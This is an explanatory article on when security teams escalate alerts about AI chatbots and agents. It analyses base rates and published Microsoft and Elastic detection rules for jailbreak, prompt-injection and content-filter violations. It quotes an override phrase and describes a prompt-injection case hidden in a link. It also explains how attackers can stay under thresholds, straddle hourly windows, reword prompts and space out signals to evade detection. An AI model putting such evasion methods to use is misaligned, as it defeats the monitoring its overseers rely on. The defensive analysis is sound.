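# When to escalate an AI security alert: repetition, unusual combinations, trust boundaries and serious consequences

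## Why security teams hold back most alerts on AI systems

A security operations centre is the group of people who watch an organisation's computer systems for signs of attack. They belong to the blue team, the people who defend systems, write detection rules and respond when something goes wrong. They spend much of their day on alerts, the records that a detector (a hand-written rule or a trained classifier) produces when an event looks like abuse. Far more alerts arrive than anyone can read, and most concern harmless events, so teams pass only some to a person, or to a slower and more expensive automatic check, for a decision. This is called escalation, and a gate is a further condition that an alert must meet before it is escalated.

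AI systems now add alerts to the same queue. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists the alerts that the company's cloud security product raises about chatbots and about agents, which are programs in which a language model calls tools to run commands, read files or send messages. One alert fires when a filter detects a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model set aside its safety rules. Another fires when passwords or keys appear in a model's answer, and a third when an application calls one of its tools in an unexpected way. Microsoft rates the first two as medium severity and the unexpected tool call as low, although only in the tool call does the system act on something outside the conversation.

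### Blocking, logging and escalating

Blocking, logging and escalating are separate decisions. Blocking stops a prompt from reaching the model or an answer from reaching the user, logging records the event, and escalating brings it to a person's attention. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, can set a filter to block harmful content, mask sensitive data with a tag, or only record what it detects. None of these settings itself notifies a person. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes another interface, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check and leaves any action, including notifying someone, to the customer's own code.

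An event can therefore be blocked without the security team seeing it. This is a risk because attackers try again. Suppose someone sends forty versions of a jailbreak and the filter blocks thirty-nine. The filter doesn't recognise the fortieth, so it gets through without raising an alert, and the thirty-nine blocks are the team's only warning. Microsoft raises alerts for blocked jailbreaks at the same severity as for unblocked ones, and in its guidance on blocked jailbreaks it still recommends further measures.

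The opposite arrangement is also common. Karen Kent, formerly of the US standards institute NIST, advises in TechTarget's *How to reduce false positive alerts and increase cybersecurity* that teams switch off checks that misfire constantly or set them to log without alerting. A log helps investigators afterwards but doesn't stop anything. If a filter has already blocked the event, holding back the alert keeps the team from learning about an attacker, but if it hasn't, the harm goes ahead unnoticed.

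### The base-rate problem

Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 sessions a day and 20 of them are abusive, a base rate of 1 in 5,000. A detector catches 90% of the abusive sessions (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Each day it will flag 18 abusive sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. If the team escalates every alert, precision, the share of escalated alerts that are real abuse, is 18 in 1,018, or 1.8%. Precision is this low even with a working detector because harmless sessions outnumber abusive ones by about 5,000 to 1.

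Axelsson made this argument about programs that search computer logs for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a computer installation that wrote a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise false alarms on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Missing some intrusions mattered much less. At the stricter false-alarm rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them lowered the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%. Nobody had then tested how many false alarms security analysts would tolerate, so Axelsson drew on studies of power stations and paper mills. He judged that most operators would have stopped trusting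 the detector by the time half its alarms were false.

He said himself that his probabilities were assumptions, and the figure of 20 abusive sessions above is one too. The mechanism has held up better than any particular number. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists it among the main causes of alert fatigue, in which analysts who get too many false alerts begin to miss real ones.

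Detectors built for AI systems also produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested classifiers for prompt injection, an attack in which text fed to a model carries instructions meant to override those of its operator. Their most accurate classifier scored 0.988 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, on a test set where attacks were common. From its error rates, they calculated that precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, would be 89% with one attack in ten prompts, 43% with one in a hundred and 7% with one in a thousand.

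A detector's precision may be even lower than this calculation suggests, because the false-positive rate often rises on real users' prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals. They set each detector to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection, then ran it on harmless prompts that real people had typed into a chatbot. One detector, MTK, flagged between 12% and 27% of those, depending on the model it was monitoring. In the example above, a fivefold rise in the false-positive rate would produce 5,000 false alerts alongside the 18 true ones, reducing precision to below 0.4%.

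### How much analysts can read

SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) estimates that 4,500 alerts a day, at ten minutes each, would occupy nearly 94 analysts working full time without breaks. At the same rate, the 1,018 alerts in the example, which come from one detector on one chatbot, would need about 21 analysts.

Ordinary security teams can't properly investigate every alert they receive. *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (TechSpective, 2026) reports a Ponemon Institute study in which the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to handle them and investigated 37%. Each person therefore handled about 230 investigations a day, at roughly two minutes each, so many of those investigations must have been cursory. The SANS 2025 survey of operations centres found that two-thirds of teams couldn't keep pace and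 that nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), a separate survey, found that false positives were still the leading operational burden. Companies with products to sell funded some of this research. Crogl, which makes an AI product for this work, commissioned the Ponemon study, and TandemTrace sponsored the SANS paper. Even so, the surveys are probably right that teams receive more alerts than they can investigate, since their results are consistent with one another and with the workload calculated above.

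It is also not new. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) repeats figures that the vendor Vectra AI published in 2023 (4,484 alerts a day, 67% of them never handled, 83% false). It also cites 2022 research by Alahmadi and colleagues on how analysts learn to ignore whole classes of alert that ordinary local behaviour explains. An analyst who does this is also applying a gate, but it is unwritten and nobody has measured its recall.

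Those surveys cover all kinds of security alerts. The best-known numbers for AI tools alone come from Intezer, a vendor of automated alert triage, and are based on its own customers' data. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) counted about 73,000 AI-related alerts among 16.9 million (0.43%) and found that their monthly number rose 685% between February and June 2026. The same post also cites 18-fold growth in six months, which does not fit the 685% figure unless it covers a different period. Alerts about coding agents, which write and run programs on a developer's machine, dominate the count, but it also includes alerts about staff connecting chatbots to company accounts and phishing emails that use the names of AI firms.

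Fishbein classed 94.1% of the alerts as noise, 5.8% as real risks without an attacker, such as an agent running with its permission prompts switched off, and 0.02% (about 15 alerts) as real attacks. The attacks she confirmed came from outside, chiefly through phishing, and none came from a customer's own agent. Much of the noise came from rules written before such agents existed. For example, the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop program set off a ransomware alert at several customers. Intezer's system closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts without anyone seeing them and escalated 5.4%. Fishbein does not say how many of the real risks were among the closed alerts, so readers cannot calculate the system's recall.

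### What a gate does to the odds

We now add a gate to the earlier chatbot example, which had 18 true alerts and 1,000 false ones. The gate passes 80% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones.

| Stage | Abusive | Harmless | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 20 | 99,980 | 0.02% | 100% |
| After the detector | 18 | about 1,000 | 1.8% | 90% |
| After the gate | 14.4 | about 20 | 42% | 72% |

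One analyst can review the remaining 34 or so alerts in less than six hours, at ten minutes each. But the gate also discards 3.6 true alerts a day.

The calculation is easier in odds, the number of true alerts divided by the number of false ones. A gate multiplies the odds by the share of true alerts it passes over the share of false alerts it passes, here 0.8/0.02 = 40. The detector works by the same rule, with a factor of 0.9/0.01 = 90. Starting from the base rate:

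20/99,980 × 90 × 40 ≈ 0.72

Odds of 0.72 to 1 mean a precision of 0.72/1.72, or 42%. To reach 90% precision, which is odds of 9 to 1, the gate would need a factor of 500 instead of 40.

A factor of forty is already generous. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) collected results that companies reported after they began scoring alerts by context. At one company, the true positive rate rose from 7.07% to 33%, and at another, the false positive rate fell from 78% to 48%. If both rates are shares of the alerts that analysts received, as practitioners usually use the terms, the odds that an alert was a true positive improved by factors of about 6.5 and 4. Uetz and colleagues treat these reports as anecdotes.

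A useful gate also has to get the factor from information the detector did not examine: what else the user did, where the data went, or what could go wrong. Shire and Kim found that raising the threshold to escalate only the most confident alerts fails for their best classifier on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The classifier gave about a third of those prompts a score of 0.9 or more, which put the false alerts among the true ones at the top of the scale.

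### Four conditions

Repetition is the simplest reason to escalate. A rule counts alerts for one entity, such as a user, account, session, address, device or agent, over a set period called the window, and escalates when the count reaches a threshold. A cash machine applies this kind of rule when it keeps a card after the third wrong PIN, since anyone can mistype once. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposed an earlier version of the idea, "waiting-time policies", as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Waiting for a second alert can greatly reduce false escalations. If each harmless prompt has a 1% chance of a false flag, a user who sends ten of them has a 9.6% chance of at least one flag but only a 0.4% chance of two or more. This calculation assumes that false flags fall at random, but in practice some subjects draw more of them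 than others. Shire and Kim's classifier flagged 31% of harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public collections. At that rate, someone whose job is to write about attacks would collect at least two flags in ten prompts about 87% of the time. The prompts came from a set designed to provoke errors, so 87% is a high-end figure, but the rule will still tend to escalate the same innocent people every day.

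A gate can instead require an unusual combination: several different kinds of minor event that occur on one entity within the window and rarely occur together in ordinary use. Uetz and colleagues give the example of a PDF reader that crashes, a newly created user account and heavy outbound traffic. None of these alone justifies an analyst's time, but all of them on the same machine within a day may mean that malware is sending data out. The reasoning is that a misconfigured program tends to set off one rule repeatedly, whereas a multi-step attack sets off different ones. The condition works only if the team can connect its records, and many teams cannot. MEA Tech Watch's *24% of cyber leaders cite lack of enterprise-wide visibility* (2026) includes SANS's summary of its latest survey, in which practitioners complained of "too many alerts that do not connect".

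The next condition is that an event crosses a trust boundary, a line between parts of a system that an organisation trusts to different degrees, such as a private code repository and the public web. The gate escalates such an event the first time it happens. Kent's example in TechTarget is a server that copies large amounts of data, which is routine if the copy goes to the company's central storage but not if it goes to an outside site. This condition works only if the boundary is drawn in the right place and legitimate work rarely crosses it. Fishbein describes an AI code editor that used a developer's own credentials to open a tunnel from the developer's machine to the public internet, with no attacker involved. Whether that counts as a false alert depends on whether the team is looking for attackers or for exposure.

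Serious consequences are a different kind of reason to escalate, because they can justify it even when an alert is probably false. A doctor's receptionist puts a call about chest pain through at once, though most chest pain is not a heart attack, and lets a headache wait. At 1.8% precision, a team reads about 56 alerts for each real one, which is worth doing if the harm prevented by catching one case outweighs the effort of reading all 56. This approach depends on judging severity well, which is difficult. In Intezer's data, a single rule at a single customer wrongly flagged a coding agent's routine work and produced 55% of all the AI-related alerts with a "critical" verdict. Uetz and colleagues ranked alerts from eight sets of conventional security data by their rules' severity levels alone. A true alert outranked a false one about 72% of the time on average, compared with 92% for the best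 combinations of conditions. Severity levels are also assigned to rules, so they reveal little about what a particular agent could do with its permissions.

### The abuse that conditions endanger

Single-shot abuse does its harm in one event. A repetition gate that requires three events will never escalate it, and a combination gate will miss it if the event triggers only one rule. The trust-boundary and serious-consequence conditions can catch it, but only if the detector flags the event.

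Slow abuse is spread over time, accounts or steps so that each part looks minor. A gate that escalates only serious consequences misses it because no single event is serious. A counter that works per account and per day misses someone who sends one bad request a day, or who sends a hundred from a hundred accounts. A longer window could catch the daily requests, but it also accumulates harmless flags. If a user sends ten harmless prompts a day and each has a 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least two flags is 0.4% in one day but about 80% over thirty days, so a gate that requires two flags would hardly filter anything over the longer window.

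The 72% recall in the worked example can mislead because it is an average over all abuse, and the 3.6 true alerts that the gate drops each day are not a random sample. If the gate requires repetition, the dropped alerts will mostly be single events and thinly spread ones. Recall for those kinds may be close to zero even when the overall figure looks acceptable. Tehabsim and colleagues found the same unevenness inside detectors, some of which ranked attacks above harmless prompts very well overall but still missed most attacks of a particular family at a strict threshold. Attackers can also adapt. An attacker who works out that a third flag triggers human review will stop at two, and the team will see only that it has fewer alerts to read.

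## Repeated violations: alert rules for Azure OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock

Alert rules that count violations are the easiest kind to inspect because Microsoft and Elastic have published theirs in full. Both companies sell software that collects an organisation's logs in one place, runs saved queries over them, and raises an alert when a query returns a result. A few lines of code in each query therefore determine which users an analyst is alerted about, and in several of the published rules those lines don't match the rule's description.

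### Microsoft's rules

singhabhi (2025), in *Part 3*, of a series on Microsoft's Defender for Cloud blog, gives a set of rules for Sentinel, the company's log-analysis product. The author, a Microsoft employee who posts under that name, wrote them for a chatbot that calls OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The post dates from December 2025 and is still at version 1.0.

The first rule covers prompt injection. It uses alerts already raised by another Microsoft product, Defender for AI Services, and doesn't examine prompts itself. When three or more alerts with "jailbreak" or "prompt injection" in the title involve the same internet address, the rule raises a new high-severity alert. Microsoft rates a single jailbreak alert as medium, so the rule gives repeated alerts from one address higher priority.

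According to the description, the three attempts must come within ten minutes from a "similar" address, but the query counts by calendar day and requires an identical address. Suppose 50 people in an office share one internet address and each send 20 harmless prompts over an eight-hour day. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of prompts and every flag becomes an alert, the address collects ten alerts a day on average, and the query fires on practically every working day. A rule that counted in ten-minute blocks would fire about once in sixteen working days. But the daily count also catches an attacker who sends one attempt every six minutes, which never puts three into the same ten minutes. Either window is defensible, but a team that reads only the description will expect the query to fire much less often than it does.

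Matching on titles leaves a smaller gap. Microsoft has an alert for "ASCII smuggling", in which an attacker hides instructions in invisible characters. The rule counts the version for models, which has "prompt injection" in its title, but skips the version for agents, whose title has neither phrase the rule looks for. This matters less because Microsoft already rates both versions as high severity on a single event. The rule also gives every alert equal weight, including jailbreak alerts where the filter let the prompt through because its confidence was low.

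The second rule counts requests that Azure's content filter blocks for material such as violence or hate speech. Its description is "users" with three or more violations in an hour, at high severity. However, the query keeps a separate count for each combination of user, session, address, application and machine. If the filter blocks someone twice in one session and twice more in a new one, the query produces two counts of two and raises no alert. Grouping by machine can also split the count within a single session, because large applications run as identical copies on several machines. If each request goes to one of three machines at random, three violations from the same session have only a one in nine chance of all reaching the same machine. Deleting session, address and machine from the grouping line would make the query match its description.

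The violations the query finds depend on how the chatbot writes its logs, which Singh and Nagdev (2025) explain in *Part 2* of the same series. The chatbot records a "FAIL" when Azure's content filter blocks a request, and the second rule counts only those records. The chatbot also runs its own check, which rejects prompts with phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" before they reach Azure. Those prompts don't get a "FAIL" and never reach Defender, so neither rule counts the crudest injection attempts.

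The sample code also builds each user's ID from the session ID, so every new session looks like a new user. Singh and Nagdev tell readers to use a real identity in production. A team that copied the sample unchanged couldn't add up one person's sessions, even with a corrected query. The first rule has a similar weakness, because in their examples Defender's alert shows the end user's address only if the application passes it along. A misspelt field name would leave the address out without causing an error.

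The third rule fires, again at high severity, when five or more users send the same prompt within an hour, which singhabhi regards as a sign of a bot network or stolen accounts. In principle, the rule could catch someone who sends one request from each of many accounts. But the query counts all prompts, including those that no filter flagged, and many people open a conversation with "hi". If 1,000 people use the chatbot in an hour and 1% of them begin with the same greeting, the rule fires in about 97% of hours.

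The query compares prompts by their hash, a short fingerprint that the application computes from the exact text. Adding a full stop changes the hash, so an attacker can evade the rule by varying the wording, while the greetings still match. Restricting the rule to prompts that the content filter blocked would exclude the greetings, but varied wording would still evade it. If the team has kept the sample's session-based IDs, one person who sends the same prompt in five sessions will look like five people acting together.

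There is also a rule for users who keep hitting the limit on request volume, rated medium. It can't run as published, because its last line filters on a column that the query never creates. Even with that repaired, the query groups only by hour, so it would pool every user's requests. singhabhi recommends that teams start with this rule and the content-filter rule because both have "very low false positive rates", but offers no measurement of either. (The post's remaining rules mostly join two sources of data, such as blocked prompts and failed sign-ins, and so belong with combination gates.)

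### Elastic's rules

Elastic's rules are for Amazon Bedrock, whose filters Amazon calls guardrails. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024) alerts on at least two violations by the same user, on the same model, in the same cloud account. Microsoft's comparable rules require three. Elastic runs the query every ten minutes over the previous 60 minutes and rates the result as medium severity, with a risk score of 47. Elastic revised the rule in July 2025, and the older version 6 has the same schedule and severity.

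The full title ends with "Over a Session", but the query contains no session field. This helps detection because violations in separate sessions add up. Grouping by model makes repetition harder to detect. Bedrock offers models from several companies, and if someone tries the same jailbreak once on each of five models, the query counts one violation per model instead of five in total.

The "user" may not be a person either. Elastic's background article on these rules gives an Amazon account identity as an example of a user ID. An employee who calls Bedrock directly may have their own identity, but a public chatbot may make all its calls under a single identity, so the rule would treat the chatbot as one user. If 1% of harmless requests are wrongly flagged, 100 harmless requests in an hour have a 26% chance of producing two or more flags, and 500 have a 96% chance.

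Elastic's second rule, *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Policy Violations Within a Single Blocked Request* (2024, revised November 2025), needs only one event. It fires when a guardrail blocks a request that breaks more than one policy, as a prompt containing both a jailbreak and someone's card number might. Elastic rates the rule as low severity, with a risk score of 21.

A third rule, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Validation Exception Errors by a Single User* (2024), counts calls that fail because their settings are wrong for the model. More than three in a clock minute produce a high-severity alert, with a risk score of 73, because they may come from someone trying to get around restrictions or run up costs. Oddly, these alerts outrank those for repeated guardrail violations. Four malformed calls in a minute look more like a bug than an attack, and Elastic lists user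 misunderstanding as a harmless cause.

| Rule | What it counts | Counted by | Window in the query | Alerts at | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, injection | Jailbreak and injection alerts | Address | Calendar day | 3 | High |
| Microsoft, content filter | Blocked requests | User, session, address, application and machine together | Clock hour | 3 | High |
| Microsoft, same prompt | Different users | Exact text of the prompt | Clock hour | 5 | High |
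| Elastic, repeated violations | Guardrail violations | User, model and account together | Last 60 minutes | 2 | Medium |
| Elastic, single request | Policies broken | Blocked request | None needed | 2 | Low |
| Elastic, failed calls | Validation errors | User and account together | Clock minute | 4 | High |

Elastic made the same kind of mistake as Microsoft. Its rule *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* (2024) is meant to catch people who bypass the filters by leaving them out of their calls. In the March 2025 version, the description specifies several such calls within one minute. The query sorts the calls into one-minute blocks but counts each user's calls across the whole log period it searches. It alerts on the sixth call, so a developer slowly testing a model without guardrails would set it off.

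### What a higher threshold buys

Neither the Microsoft post nor Elastic's rule pages report a measured precision for any of these rules. Elastic's background article describes one threshold, for the volume of text a model handles, as a simple choice based on "existing experience". Simple arithmetic on the counts can still indicate what to expect.

Suppose a harmless user sends 20 requests within the window and the filter wrongly flags each with probability 1%, independently of the others. The chance of at least k flags in n requests, each flagged with probability p, is the binomial sum

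P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), for j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n requests the filter flags. For the attackers, assume that the filter flags each abusive request with probability 0.7.

| Flags needed | Harmless user, 20 requests | One-request attack | Three-request attack | Five-request attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 70% | 97% | 99.8% |
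| 2 | 1.7% | 0% | 78% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0% | 34% | 84% |

A threshold of three reduces the number of harmless users escalated by a factor of about 180. It misses every one-request attack, however good the filter is. It also misses two-thirds of the three-request attacks, because the filter has to flag all three requests, and the chance of that is 0.7³, or 0.34. Elastic's threshold of two escalates about 17 times as many harmless users as a threshold of three but catches more than twice as many three-request attacks. For a small internal chatbot, where 1.7% of users might be two or three people, a threshold of two is probably better.

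These results are sensitive to the false-flag rate. singhabhi writes that "1-3% is typical for production systems", apparently meaning the share of requests that fail the check, and explains that most traffic is legitimate. If most of those failures are false, the false-flag rate could be 3%. A harmless user would then have a 2.1% chance of reaching three flags in 20 requests. The false-flag rate would have risen threefold, but false escalations would have risen twentyfold. A threefold rise in false flags is quite plausible, because one of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested misfired much more often on real users' prompts than on curated ones.

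The table also assumes that all flags are counted together, but counting by clock hour often splits them. If three violations occur at 10:50, 10:58 and 11:05, Microsoft's content-filter rule counts two in one hour and one in the next, so neither hour reaches the threshold of three. If a burst of three lasts m minutes from first to last and starts at a random moment, the chance that it crosses the hour is m/60. For a 20-minute burst that is one in three, which reduces the 34% in the table to 23%. A burst of five flagged requests still triggers the alert if it crosses a single boundary, because at least three fall on one side. But someone who knows where the boundary falls can trigger the filter twice just before eleven o'clock and twice just after without causing an alert.

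Elastic's query for repeated violations largely avoids this because its 60-minute look-back moves forward with each run. Any two violations up to 50 minutes apart are certain to fall within the same look-back at least once. However, this can produce duplicate alerts. Two violations close together stay in view for as many as six runs, and each row that a query returns in Elastic's software becomes an alert, so one user's two violations could produce six alerts. Elastic's *Suppress detection alerts* explains that a rule creates an alert every time it meets its criteria unless the team switches on suppression, which merges the duplicates.

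### When false flags cluster

People who work on certain subjects get far more false flags than everyone else, but the calculation so far treats every harmless request as equally likely to be flagged.

Suppose that 1% of harmless users work on topics where the filter flags 30% of requests, and that it flags 1% of requests from everyone else. The 30% is about the rate that Shire and Kim found on their deliberately difficult security prompts. If 10,000 harmless users send 20 requests each, the expected numbers of users escalated are as follows.

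| Flags needed | From 9,900 ordinary users | From 100 users on sensitive topics | Sensitive-topic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,803 | 100 | 5% |
| 2 | 167 | 99 | 37% |
| 3 | 10 | 96 | 91% |
| 5 | 0 | 76 | almost 100% |

Counting works very well on the first group but hardly at all on the second. A threshold of three produces about 106 false escalations instead of the 10 that the independent model predicts, and 100 people account for about nine in ten of the 106. If two attackers also send five requests each, 1.6% of escalated users are attackers with the clustered flags, compared with about 14% under the independent model.

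Raising the threshold further, from three flags to five, doesn't fix the rule. It spares only 20 of the 96 sensitive-topic users and cuts the chance of catching a five-request attack from 84% to 17%. The filter would have to flag every one of the attacker's requests to catch the attack, while any five flags across an innocent specialist's 20 requests would still trigger an alert.

A better remedy is to compare users with their own past. Sentinel already builds a baseline of how many requests each user normally makes, according to singhabhi, and a team could do the same for flags. An accountant who suddenly reached three flags would then stand out, while a toxicologist who draws six every day would not. Alternatively, the team can exempt a list of people whose work attracts false flags. Both remedies give more room to an attacker who steals the toxicologist's account, or to a toxicologist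 with bad intentions, than to anyone else. The team might still accept that risk, since otherwise analysts would see alerts about the same hundred people every day and eventually stop reading them.

### Whether repetition shows intent

Both publishers justify counting violations as a way to infer the user's intent. singhabhi writes that multiple injection attempts indicate intentional malicious behaviour. Elastic says more cautiously of its rule that repeated violations imply a user "may be" trying to get round security controls. Both views have a sound basis, because a determined attacker who fails once will adjust the prompt and try again, as Microsoft points out in announcing injection alerts for its Copilot assistant.

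Harmless users also try again, and the application may encourage them to. When the content filter blocks a prompt, Singh and Nagdev advise the developer to show only a vague message that an operational error occurred, so that attackers don't learn which words to avoid. This is sensible, but a person who sees that message will naturally assume that something has broken and try again. The application's own phrase check explicitly asks the user to rephrase. Suppose every harmless user who gets a false flag sends the same prompt twice more, and the filter flags it each time. The share of harmless users with three flags then rises from 0.1% to 18%, the same as the share with one flag, so a threshold of three catches as many harmless users as a threshold of one. If only one in ten of them retries like this, the share with three flags is still nearly 2%.

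A rule could use the prompt hash from Microsoft's third rule to count only different flagged prompts. A frustrated user who resends the same text would then register one violation instead of three, while an attacker who keeps adjusting the wording would still be counted each time. This wouldn't help a harmless user who rephrases as asked.

A flag doesn't always concern something the user wrote, either. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, the detector behind the jailbreak alerts, looks for attacks in users' prompts and for instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages that the model reads. In an example from Microsoft's guidance of March 2026, a finance analyst receives a link to a news article and asks an AI tool to summarise it. The link ends with an instruction to the model, which the tool passes along with the request. Microsoft notes that the analyst "has done nothing unsafe". If the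 analyst asked for the summary three times and a detector caught the hidden instruction each time, three violations would be recorded against the analyst. The alert would still be useful because the attack is real, but the attacker is whoever sent the link.

Some users break the rules repeatedly on purpose without meaning harm, because they are testing a new model or an updated guardrail policy. Elastic's instructions for investigating its alert include checking for such tests. Elastic also lists overly strict policies as a harmless cause, in which case many users would reach the threshold at once. The analyst should read the account's prompts from the past 24 hours and its other alerts from the past 48, since these longer periods are more likely to show intent than the rule's own 60-minute window. Reading the prompts helps distinguish three reworded versions of the same jailbreak from three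 questions about drug doses, which the rule counts the same way.

Repetition is good evidence that a flag has a lasting cause, but much weaker evidence that the cause is an attacker. A single violation doesn't rule out intent, because an attacker with a prompt that works needs to send it only once.

Elastic's single-request rule is a partial answer, because it can alert on the first event if that event breaks several policies. A team can run it alongside the counting rule. But two policies broken by one text are weaker evidence than they appear, because both violations may have the same innocent cause. For example, a support worker who pastes in a customer's angry email may set off both the threat filter and the personal data filter. This may be why Elastic gives the rule a low rating, although Elastic doesn't explain the choice. A team that can't read all its alerts is likely to leave these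 until last because of that rating.

The rule also requires the guardrail to have blocked the request. If a customer has set the guardrail only to record violations, the prompt reaches the model and the single-request rule doesn't trigger. The repeated-violation rule counts any violation the guardrail detects, blocked or not, but triggers only after a second one. An attacker who violates one policy once triggers neither rule.

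## Unusual combinations: risk scores in a simulated cloud

A security team can require a combination of events by writing a query that joins two sets of records and returns a result only when both concern the same entity. singhabhi publishes three such queries alongside the counting rules for Azure chatbots and rates all three high or critical severity.

### Joining two detectors

The first query looks for users with both a flagged prompt and a failed sign-in, on the theory that an intruder has probably taken over their account. Suppose half of intruders fail a sign-in, and 5% of ordinary users do so in the same period because they mistype. The query then keeps 50% of true alerts and 5% of false ones, which multiplies the odds that an alert is true by ten. It helps little against employees who send jailbreaks from their own accounts. They mistype no more often than anyone else, so the query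 drops 95% of those cases.

Like Microsoft's rule on request volume, the published query can't run until someone repairs its last line. Its one-hour limit applies only to the prompts, so the rule's other settings decide how far back it searches for failed sign-ins. If it searches back two weeks, far more than 5% of ordinary users will have a failed sign-in, and most of the factor of ten disappears. The query also matches the chatbot's user ID to the person's sign-in name. A team that kept the sample code's session-based IDs would get no matches and therefore no alerts, with no sign that anything was wrong.

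The second query joins flagged prompts to alerts from Microsoft's own detector, Defender for AI Services. singhabhi argues that confidence is very high when both flag the same user, and rates the result as critical. But the query matches on the application, not the user. If Defender raises one alert about a chatbot, every user of that chatbot with a flagged prompt in the past hour appears in the results. With 5,000 requests an hour and a 1% false-flag rate, the results would include about 50 harmless requests. Matching on the user would fix this, but one prompt could still set off both detectors, much as one text can break two of Elastic's policies.

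The third query looks for requests from internet addresses on a list of known threats. It doesn't also require a flagged prompt, so it tests only one condition.

Each join covers one combination that somebody thought of in advance. A team with 29 detection rules has 406 possible pairs and won't write a query for each. Risk-based alerting avoids the need for these queries by keeping a running score for each entity. Each signal, a minor detection that nobody reads by itself, raises the score of the entities it concerns, and the team sees an alert only when a score crosses a threshold. The companies whose reports Uetz and colleagues collected said that similar scoring had made their alerts more precise. A company has much more trouble identifying the attacks its scoring discarded, because it may never learn of them.

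### A simulated company

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. Because the researcher plants the attacks in a simulation, all of them are known. The simulated company has 200 employees, 343 managed devices and 23 services running on 166 machines, and it trains its own AI models. Its 35 types of logs record about 415,000 events a day.

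The simulator adds 26 types of attack and labels every event that belongs to one. Some are intrusions into running programs, such as a service that suddenly opens a command shell. Others are abuses of access, such as an engineer who uses emergency privileges when there is no emergency. In one type, theft of model weights, an employee's personal test job loads the production checkpoint, the file that holds the trained model. The simulator also adds legitimate activity that resembles attacks, including outage repairs, nightly backups and new software, so that false alarms have realistic causes.

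Each of the main runs lasts 36 hours. The detectors spend the first 12 learning what is normal, and Canale scores the remaining 24. Ten runs with different random seeds together contain 359 scored attacks. The main measure is recall at no more than ten false positives a day, which is the share of attacks found by working down the alerts from the highest score and stopping before the false ones exceed that limit.

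The results may be optimistic for two reasons. The paper is a single-author preprint testing an architecture from the same author's design essay, although many of the results are unfavourable to the design and the code is public. Also, every layer of the simulated company keeps logs, and every event carries the identifiers needed to link it to others, so Canale describes the positive results as best cases.

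The simulated company also has about 35 attacks a day, which no real company of 200 people does. An alert counts as true if any event behind it belongs to an attack, so with this many attacks some alerts may count as true by chance. Precision would also be much lower at a realistic base rate. With one attack a month, a method that finds 63% of attacks at ten false positives a day would produce about 480 false alerts for each attack it found.

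### How risk adds up and decays

Each detector gives its signal a score *s* between 0 and 1. The scoring method then discounts the signal by *f*, the number of times a day its rule fires:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

A signal with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.82 if its rule fires once a day, 0.45 at ten firings and 0.08 at a hundred. This is rarity weighting. The weight then raises the entity's current risk, *r*:

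r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

This formula is called a noisy-OR. If each weight were the probability that its signal was right, and the signals erred independently, *r* would be the probability that at least one of them was right. Risk halves every six hours if nothing else happens.

According to the paper's appendix, an entity raises an alert when its risk reaches 0.7 and either signals from two different rules have contributed to that risk or a single signal has a weight of at least 0.5. The entity then raises no further alerts for six hours.

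This is looser than always requiring a combination of different rules. A signal with a score of 0.9 from a rule that fires less than about three times a day has a weight above 0.7, so it raises an alert alone. Some single-shot abuse can therefore trigger an alert, provided that a detector recognises it and the rule is rare. Five signals of weight 0.3 from the same rule in quick succession bring the risk to 0.83, but they don't raise an alert until a different rule fires. That would spare the toxicologist who sets off the same content filter every day, as long as they set off nothing else.

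Timing matters a great deal. Two signals of weight 0.5 that arrive together produce a risk of 0.75 and an alert. If they arrive *t* hours apart, the first has partly decayed, and the risk after the second is

0.5 + 0.25 × 2^(−t/6)

This reaches 0.7 only if *t* is below about 1.9 hours. Adding more signals doesn't necessarily trigger an alert. With one such signal every six hours, the risk after each signal rises from 0.5 to 0.63 to 0.66 and levels off at 0.67, so an alert never comes. Nor does one come at any other regular spacing above about 4.8 hours.

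A longer memory has the same drawback as a longer counting window. When Canale raised the half-life from 1 hour to 24, false positives rose from 9.7 to 120 a day, and recall within the budget fell from 56% to 33%. Even with a 24-hour half-life, an attacker could avoid an alert by spacing signals of weight 0.5 about 20 hours apart. Canale recommends a separate detector for slow attacks.

### Results within ten false positives a day

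The table shows each method's results on the ten runs, first with all its alerts and then within the budget. "Tuned" rules have exceptions for entities that set them off harmlessly during the first 12 hours, much as a security team adds exceptions by hand.

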